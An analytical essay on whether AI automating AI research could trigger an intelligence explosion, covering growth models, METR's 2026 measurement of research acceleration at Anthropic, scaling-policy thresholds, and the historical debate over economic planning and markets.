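Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this work in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that r might well be above 1. In a companion paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated what would follow, using values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They let r fall as software approached its limits, so no run continued forever. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that AI would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about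 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

A range from 0.4 to 3.6 includes everything from progress that quickly fades to progress that quickly explodes. Historical data cannot narrow the range much, because computing power grew alongside the number of researchers. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in such estimates may have come from having more chips for experiments.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

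If researchers depended heavily on those chips, adding artificial researchers without adding computing power would achieve much less than the simple equation predicts. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this dependence. They collected data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily one can replace the other (the elasticity of substitution).

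What the result means depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. If it is 0.5, and researchers and computing power start out equally important, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the rate of research, because each would spend nearly all their time waiting to use the computers. If the elasticity is well above 1, extra researchers can make up for the lack of computing power by designing better experiments.

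Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of about 2.6 when they counted all of a laboratory's computing power, which suggests no serious bottleneck. When they instead counted how many experiments the laboratory could run on models as large as the best of the day, the estimate was roughly zero, which suggests an extremely tight bottleneck. The estimates differ because the largest models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment did not get much cheaper over the decade, even though computing did.

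The choice between the two figures depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, a laboratory can test thousands of ideas with little computing power. If many improvements appear only at full size, the number of large experiments limits the pace of progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They suggest that companies could settle the question by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and computing power. Whitfill also pointed out in an online comment that the analysis starts once AI can fully replace a researcher, so it does not cover the years before that.

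Better software may be of limited use without more chips, even if experiments are plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that many improvements in AI algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals computing power multiplied by software quality, but software quality above the level of computing power adds nothing. With 100 units of computing power, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 200 has no effect unless computing power also increases.

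But researchers may have found improvements for large models because they expected to have larger models every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the chips they had. University laboratories already do this because they cannot afford more.

### Ord on generation time

Under the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential ends in a finite-time singularity. Ord showed in August 2026 that this result depends on the equation's form, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity.

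To find out whether a quantity reaches infinity in finite time, divide its growth into small steps and add up how long each takes. If the rate of growth at level A is f(A), the total time is

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting level to infinity

A singularity occurs if A, the number of artificial researchers, reaches infinity in a finite time. If each researcher's productivity rises only in proportion to the logarithm of A, because a larger community provides more colleagues to learn from, then A grows at the rate kA log A. This is faster than any exponential, but A never reaches infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil had preferred this kind of equation.

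Such cases are rare as long as improvement is continuous. In practice AI improves in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, and it matters more than the size of the improvement.

If A grows continuously according to the equation dA/dt = A², starting at 1 and with time in years, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If AI instead goes through one generation a year and adds A² each time, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. A remains finite at every date because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. But if each generation adds just 1 to A, and the first takes six months, the next three months, then six weeks, and so on, infinitely many generations fit into one year, and A reaches infinity at the end of it.

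A singularity in this model therefore requires the generation time to approach zero quickly. Generation times of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, as Moravec had found in his own model. Ord thinks generation time very likely has a lower limit. Rewriting the instructions that surround a model can take an AI seconds, but training a better model takes months and inventing a new way to make chips takes decades. The fastest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out.

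Growth would speed up while AI shortened the time between its generations, continue at a much faster exponential rate once that time reached its minimum, and finally level off. If the minimum were three months and each generation were 50 per cent more capable than the last, capability would rise about fivefold a year. This would fall short of a singularity, but a regulator who took two years to write a rule would finish with systems about 25 times as capable as those at the start.

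Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models. These would be easier to check than most measures of capability, since they require only dates. But neither the generation time nor the growth rate over a limited period is enough to show whether a singularity is coming. Capability would never become infinite if its monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, from 10 per cent to 20 to 30 and so on, even though the first three months might suggest that it would.

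The choice of measure can also mislead. When a system stops making mistakes, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches 100 per cent. A system could score infinity on the first measure and still do only a narrow range of work.

### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask what companies would have to measure to know whether the loop is strong enough. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that reaches infinity in finite time, and focus on a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

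Their method multiplies the elasticities around the loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Suppose that 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 2 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.3 per cent. The loop then contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The existing stock of algorithms also directly affects how fast researchers can improve it, which might add 0.5. The total is 1.1, and progress accelerates because this is above 1. If the 0.3 fell to 0.2, the total would be 0.9 and the acceleration would die out.

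This total plays the same role as p in the simple equation, but each of its parts can change over time, and one weak part weakens the whole loop. A company could improve its algorithms rapidly and still see no acceleration if better algorithms did little to make its models more capable.

To estimate the total, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They assumed that the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort both triple every year, so r is about 1. Given how the index usually rises with computing power, tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The loop would sustain itself only if those seven points tripled research effort in turn, which requires each point to raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent.

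The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9 per cent a point. The paper concludes that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger. These figures come from the paper's September 2026 version, which predates METR's November report.

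Both numbers could easily be wrong. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate and, according to the paper, is very likely too high. It also applies only to the work that people do. If that work accounts for a third of research costs, a fourfold gain raises overall research effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent a point. But the threshold could also be too high. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. With everything else unchanged, this would cut the threshold to about 7 per cent, so an actual figure of 9 per cent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

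Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, had already called the calibration "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR, where both work. They thought several bottlenecks might make an acceleration end early, but they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and would not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also complained that companies keep private data that would help answer the question, such as the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents.

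The 15 per cent test covers only the software loop. More capable AI also earns more money, which buys more chips and data to improve AI further. This wider loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop could not, but it would work more slowly because data centres take years to build. Spending also cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely. A budget that began at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year would reach 81 per cent after four years if output stayed the same. Local opposition is already slowing construction in the United States, where Cunningham and colleagues count at least 20 cancelled data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

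An acceleration might also be short. If the software that runs a chip's basic calculations is 50 per cent efficient, AI can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. The robot quickly strips the low branches, and people still have to climb for the rest. In METR's tests on one training program, agents found cheap improvements at first but almost none after a few thousand dollars of spending. Each new model may be able to find slightly harder improvements, so the long-term effect depends on how quickly that ability grows compared with the difficulty of the improvements that remain.

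Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Research on algorithms suits AI because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a new teaching method or a peace agreement works. Self-improvement needs only the narrow capabilities, so AI research could accelerate while medicine, construction and public administration changed slowly.

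Success at the narrow tasks might eventually spread to other work. An AI working only to raise test scores could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in almost any job. Until then, the productivity figures that Nordhaus watched might barely move, and the earliest signs of an acceleration would be in the companies' own research records.

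## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research, 2025–2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR study some of those records. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. To interpret that finding, it helps to separate four quantities that people often confuse: the share of a company's code that AI writes, how much faster researchers work with AI, how much faster the company's models improve, and how much research AI does without people.

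AI can write most of a laboratory's code yet speed up its progress only modestly, and it might still be unable to complete one research project alone. Suppose a laboratory's researchers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, and AI takes over 90 per cent of that work without using any of their time. A week's work then takes 64 per cent of a week, so each researcher is about 1.56 times as fast. If better algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, algorithms improve only 1.25 times as fast (the square root of 1.56). If algorithms account for two-thirds of the improvement in models, and larger training runs for the rest, the models improve about 1.17 times as fast.

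### Code and the speed of researchers

Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). This share doesn't distinguish difficult code from routine code, and it leaves out the time people spend instructing Claude and checking its work.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate AI's effect on research output from the amount of code written. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. If each line was as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. That assumption is doubtful, because people ask for programs they would not previously have bothered to write when code takes little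 effort to produce, and an agent may use 200 lines where a person would use 50. Kwa described the result as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

Researchers can also ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants thought AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gains in speed and value can differ because someone who makes three charts in the time one used to take gains little if the first chart answered the question.

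METR had good reason to doubt even the lower figures. In a randomised trial it ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to their effect in 2026, but the trial is still a strong reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

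Anthropic's staff have given much higher estimates. In April 2026 the company reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos model. One interpretation of such a figure, discussed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that AI is as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. The post calls this "serial labor acceleration" and describes a fourfold gain of this kind as very unlikely.

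By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR took the figure from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, so it is weaker evidence of a 12-fold productivity gain than of staff finding the new model much more useful.

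### Research that AI does by itself

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The company put the share at under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, using its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work, and a task can count towards the share even if a person chose it and checks the result, so the index does not measure how many staff have become unnecessary.

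OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Such a system could save researchers a great deal of time without being able to replace them. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

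Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to full automation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They used "shadow evaluations", in which AI agents work on the question of a real but unpublished research paper, so the agents cannot look up the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two such projects, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. An OpenAI model tested on one of the questions gave a similar result.

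The trial covered only two papers, used older models than the ones behind METR's findings, and didn't measure how much the agents would have helped researchers who worked with them. The papers' authors may also have judged the AI's work against the approach they had chosen themselves. The result is still useful because it separates engineering from the judgement needed to turn experiments into a worthwhile paper.

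Research could speed up a great deal before AI can do all of it. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for missing this possibility. It also thought that Anthropic relied too heavily on a small, badly framed staff survey and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the speed of progress inside an AI company. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published a version on 5 November. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff surveys and forecasts for future models. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few data requests and kept some sensitive subjects out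 of the interviews.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models matter because someone who saw only the public ones could explain the pattern as a single jump when Mythos appeared.

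Overall, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

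Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. That figure is a share of the increase in Anthropic's speed, not of its total progress. If the company is moving at twice its old speed and AI explains 80 per cent of the increase, it would still be moving at 1.2 times its old speed without AI.

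METR had enough data to rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. Other possible causes, such as a hiring spree or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but were less likely to have kept it going for a year. Progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which fits the explanation that AI was responsible, and interviews with staff also supported it. But METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80 per cent applies only to the situation a year later.

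AI still helped mostly by working alongside people. According to an Associated Press report published by KSL, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this could change soon. METR found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop further progress within twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

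### How far the evidence supports a doubling

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR could still say which of its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but depends on them for access and for free use of their models.

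According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord read the public part of the evidence differently. Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimated an acceleration of only about 1.4 times.

A hypothetical example shows how much one jump can change the result. Suppose a company's models used to gain 12 points a year and then gained 23 in the latest year, or 1.9 times as many. If 6 of the 23 came from a single unusually large training run, the remaining 17 are only 1.4 times the old rate. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic had allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. His reply is fair, but it leaves outsiders unable to settle the disagreement.

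Other checks mostly supported METR's result. METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and sets of tests, and nearly every version still gave a figure of about two. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against rival companies' models, perhaps because the company had started behind and was catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

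A more serious limitation is that the tests mostly use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and companies can train models on large numbers of such tasks. An AI's progress on these tasks might double in speed without the same speedup in its ability to choose a research question or manage a hospital. The tests could also understate progress. METR noted that mathematics scores had not begun to rise much faster even as AI began to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

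The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by 15 to 30 per cent in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong. Such reactions are good evidence that the finding was unexpected, but they do not independently confirm METR's measurement.

### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

If the pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that AI was speeding them up about tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

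1. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If algorithms used to supply two units of progress a year and larger runs one, doubling the total means going from three units to six. Larger runs still supply one, so algorithms have to supply five, or 2.5 times as many as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of the figure in the first step, which is 4 to 9 times.
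3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 for this reason, and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense is more valuable than a tenfold increase in staff. It is as if each researcher could do everything ten times as fast.

The table starts from the 2.5 in the first step and changes one assumption at a time. Only the last row allows for ideas getting harder to find.

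| Assumption | Speed-up of labour needed |
|---|---|
| Progress has doubled, and labour and computing power matter equally | 6 times |
| Progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as Ord suggests | 2.6 times |
| Labour accounts for 70 per cent of research and computing power for 30 per cent | 3.7 times |
| Labour accounts for 30 per cent and computing power for 70 per cent | 21 times |
| Labour can easily replace computing power (elasticity of 2.6) | 4.5 times |
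| Ideas get harder to find, and AI has driven the faster pace for six months | 32 times |

The fifth row uses Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of the elasticity. Under their lower estimate, which is close to zero, labour alone could not produce a doubling. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, that is some evidence against the lower estimate.

The last row assumes that algorithms used to triple in efficiency every year and that the return to research, r, is 1. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, algorithms would be about 2.3 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and each further improvement would take 2.3 times as much research effort. Because labour supplies only half of that effort, it would have to speed up by a further factor of about five, to about 32 times its original speed.

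On these assumptions, r would have to be about 3.5 to bring the total down to Cotra's figure of ten, or 1.8 if AI had driven the acceleration for only three months. A value of 3.5 is near the top of the range that Davidson and Houlden used in their simulations. A higher r also makes an intelligence explosion more likely, so the assumptions that make a tenfold speed-up sufficient also favour an explosion.

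Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but both numbers are very uncertain, so the agreement is only weak support for her estimate. She makes a much stronger qualitative point that, unless labour is the only thing that matters in AI research, speeding up overall progress by a given amount requires speeding up researchers by more.

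### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Cotra also wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. A doubling alone does not show that the acceleration will compound, because harder problems may cancel out the gains from each new model.

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam calculated two months earlier, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), that the loop from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. His calculation and METR's measure different things, but a simple growth model allows a rough comparison.

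Suppose that, through AI's help with research, each improvement leads to a further one x times as large, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Once growth settles, progress is 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would be without AI. If x reaches 1, the speed never settles. In this model, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak to reach that threshold has an x of 0.1 to 0.2, so AI makes progress 11 to 25 per cent faster.

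METR's best guess implies a stronger loop. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed and would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed without AI, then AI makes progress 67 per cent faster and x is 0.4. The loop would have to be two and a half times as strong to run away. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is right and AI still accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, x is about 0.23, close to the top of Naam's range. In a calibration also from September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop had a little over half the strength it needed to run away.

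None of these estimates puts the loop past the threshold, but they all assume that x stays the same. If AI moves from helping researchers to running whole projects, x could rise quickly, and a company would need several more generations of models to tell whether it had. METR's data shows one change of pace, but a year is too short to tell reliably whether the new pace is increasing. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen again recently.

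### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, sets a threshold for when AI is speeding up the company's research dangerously. A model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would a doubling of the rate of progress, which the policy defines as two years' worth of improvement in one.

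Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the pace the company would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must also be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. OpenAI's April 2025 rules set a much higher threshold for "Critical" self-improvement, requiring either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By METR's figures, Anthropic could reach its own threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's.

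In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, but such estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

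Anthropic changed its position as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold.

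Anthropic based that decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because the policy lets the company act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. Acting early makes sense for a warning system, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is already months old. But the public cannot check a decision based on unpublished forecasts, and Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or when it expected them.

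Zinner writes that at the threshold the company plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, strengthen security, and test its models' aims more systematically. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and its position under the policy.

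## Whether markets would become obsolete, 1920–2026

Even a very large speed-up in AI research would not end markets by itself. People who say markets will become obsolete usually expect one of three outcomes: a machine might plan the economy better than prices do, goods might become so plentiful that nobody needs prices, or markets might continue while most people have nothing to sell. Each outcome needs its own argument, and the third conflicts with the other two because trade would continue.

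### Mises, Hayek and Lange on planning

The modern argument about planning began when Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, asked how a state that owned every mine and factory could tell whether it was using them well. He accepted that people would still trade consumer goods. A teetotaller would swap his beer ration, and if one cigar regularly fetched five cigarettes, officials would have to respect that rate. But machines and raw materials would have no prices, because they would never change hands. Suppose planners must choose between a dam, which needs more concrete, and a coal-fired power station, which needs more steel and more miners. Without prices, they have no common unit for adding up the materials and labour each one needs and comparing the totals.

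By the 1930s the argument was about whether planners could calculate prices. The economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that a set of simultaneous equations describes the right prices for a socialist economy. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins answered that nobody could solve thousands of such equations. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error, raising a price when buyers wanted more than factories supplied and lowering it when they wanted less. According to the 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, Lange also proposed a statue of Mises for the board's great hall, because Mises had forced socialists to face the problem.

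In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. He held that no single person or office ever has the data that a planner's equations need. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. Statistics leave it out because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality. Prices let people act on such knowledge without sharing it. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of users economise without needing to know why.

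In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange thought it had become easy to answer his old opponents, because a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic computer in which the search for the right prices causes booms and slumps. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and he would have kept the market for those.

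Lange's reply addresses the arithmetic but not Hayek's point about knowledge. A fast computer is little help to a planner who has the wrong numbers, and a factory manager who wants an easy target has good reason to report false ones.

### Planning as an optimisation problem

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, worked out how much arithmetic a complete plan would take. He considered linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered. It finds the quantities of many goods that give the greatest total value without using more labour, steel or other inputs than exist. With n goods, m limits on inputs and an answer accurate to within ε, the best methods Shalizi could cite need a number of steps proportional to

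(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of limits grows in proportion to the number of goods, n, the work grows as n^3.5, so doubling the number of goods multiplies the work by about 11. Accepting a less precise answer barely reduces the work, which depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error, ε.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously supposed that a desktop computer could plan for all of them in one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to a customer in Smolensk, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two goods. With 1,000 locations, the plan would have to cover 12 billion goods.

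| Goods in the plan | Work compared with 12 million goods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1 | 1 second |
| 24 million | 11 times | 11 seconds |
| 120 million | 3,200 times | 53 minutes |
| 12 billion | 32 billion times | 1,000 years |

A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do roughly 50 million times as much precise arithmetic per second as a 2012 desktop computer. If the chips could share the work perfectly, the plan would take about ten minutes instead of a thousand years. If coordination wasted 99.9 per cent of their power, it would take about a week. Mathematicians have also found methods for which the work grows, in theory, only as about n^2.4. But planners need to know when people want each good as well as where. Dividing the plan into 50 weeks multiplies the work by nearly 900,000 at Shalizi's exponent, so the ten-minute calculation would take 17 years.

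In *Against Hayek* (2007), Cockshott and Cottrell are more hopeful about computerised planning. Most products are made directly from only a few others, so nearly all the numbers in the equations are zero and a computer can skip them. This helps most when planners have already decided which final goods they want.

Deciding how many towels would make up for one fewer coat is harder than the arithmetic of planning. Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions of goods in advance, but someone still has to choose those proportions. Shalizi points out that a whole economy cannot aim for profit as a firm can, because profits are claims on goods and the economy would be maximising its claims on itself. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then fill in millions of details according to their own preferences. Even a superintelligent planner that could do every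 sum instantly would face this problem, because people disagree about what they want.

The planner could learn a good deal about what people wanted by giving everyone an income and watching what they bought. This would create a market in consumer goods, which Mises had expected socialism to keep. The planner would also need something like prices for its own decisions. Hayek argued that even a single mind with all the facts would have to assign each resource a number showing its value in other uses. A machine that planned better than markets might therefore eliminate the private owners and traders of steel but keep shops and prices.

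### AI and local knowledge

AI weakens Hayek's objection most where it can learn what only the person on the spot used to know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters and its local managers, as in a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has reason to study the neighbourhood's tastes, because she can profit from what she learns even if she falls out with headquarters. In the model, it is better for her to own the café if nobody else can acquire that knowledge. If AI can extract it from sales records, headquarters can both own the café and use the knowledge.

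Headquarters must also be able to handle the information. Suppose there are N similar cafés, and headquarters can keep track of K of them. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters coordinates her café with others. Let α be the fraction of that effort's value that she could produce without headquarters. In the model, central ownership is sure to be better if

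λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 12 times as valuable if headquarters can follow only ten of the cafés. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, coordination has to make effort only just over 1.2 times as valuable.

Some businesses used computers to centralise decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that computers help large firms, though cheaper transport and imports probably helped too. It is weak evidence for planning a whole economy, because even Walmart, which decides centrally what each shop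 will stock, buys from suppliers and competes for customers at market prices. It can use those prices to judge whether its decisions were good, and an economy with a single owner would lose that check.

In his published comment *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support conclusions about socialism. He adds that knowledge can also move away from a central office. A restaurant chain keeps much of its skill in marketing and supply at headquarters, and AI could give the owner of a single restaurant the same skill in forecasting demand and managing stock. Whether that happens depends on how many people can get capable AI and on competition among the companies that sell it.

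Another reply is that AI would make the economy harder to plan, because firms would use it too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow that machines may multiply the situations a planner has to consider. As a rough test, Shalizi's exponent implies that a planner with a thousand times the computing power could handle only about seven times as many goods. If independent firms used the same technology to offer ten times as many products, the planner would fall behind.

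The reply depends on the firms staying independent. A single owner of most of the world's computing power could permit fewer products and would have no rivals whose plans it had to guess. Customers also don't necessarily benefit from complexity. Trading programs that react to one another within microseconds, for example, make markets harder to predict without lowering the price of everyday goods such as bread.

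A planner would also need a continuing supply of new knowledge. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues in which people who rely on AI agents learn less for themselves, and so add less to the general knowledge that everyone uses. In the extreme case, this general knowledge gradually disappears. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. Both results are theoretical, and they would matter less if AI made the discoveries itself, but they are still a reason to doubt that a planner could gather all knowledge in one place without loss.

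### AI agents and the cost of trading

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because using the market is costly. A manager can give an employee a new task without finding a supplier, haggling over the price and signing a contract. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues examine what could happen if AI agents did the searching, haggling and contracting very cheaply. Their argument requires capable agents but not an intelligence explosion.

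Suppose a driver would pay £8 to park in someone's drive for an afternoon, and the owner would accept £5. If arranging it takes £2 worth of each person's time, that outweighs the £3 gain and they do not bother, but they would if their agents could settle it for a penny. Markets could spread this way to many things too small to trade today, and firms might buy from outsiders what they now do for themselves.

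Easier trading also has drawbacks. When a job application takes no effort, an employer may receive ten thousand of them, and sellers may learn to hide charges from agents as they do from people. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall. Agents could also make large firms cheaper to run, so it is unclear whether firms would grow or shrink. In either case, this use of AI extends markets instead of replacing them.

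### Abundance and the role of money

OpenAI has made the best-known suggestion that money might lose its purpose. By 2023 it was warning investors on its website to think of their investment in the spirit of a donation, since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI did not argue there that money would disappear.

Some things would stay scarce even if production became very cheap. Land in a particular place, electricity, metals and computing time would remain limited, at least for a while. There would still be only one original of each painting and a fixed number of front-row seats. People would also still want the attention of particular people, whose time is limited.

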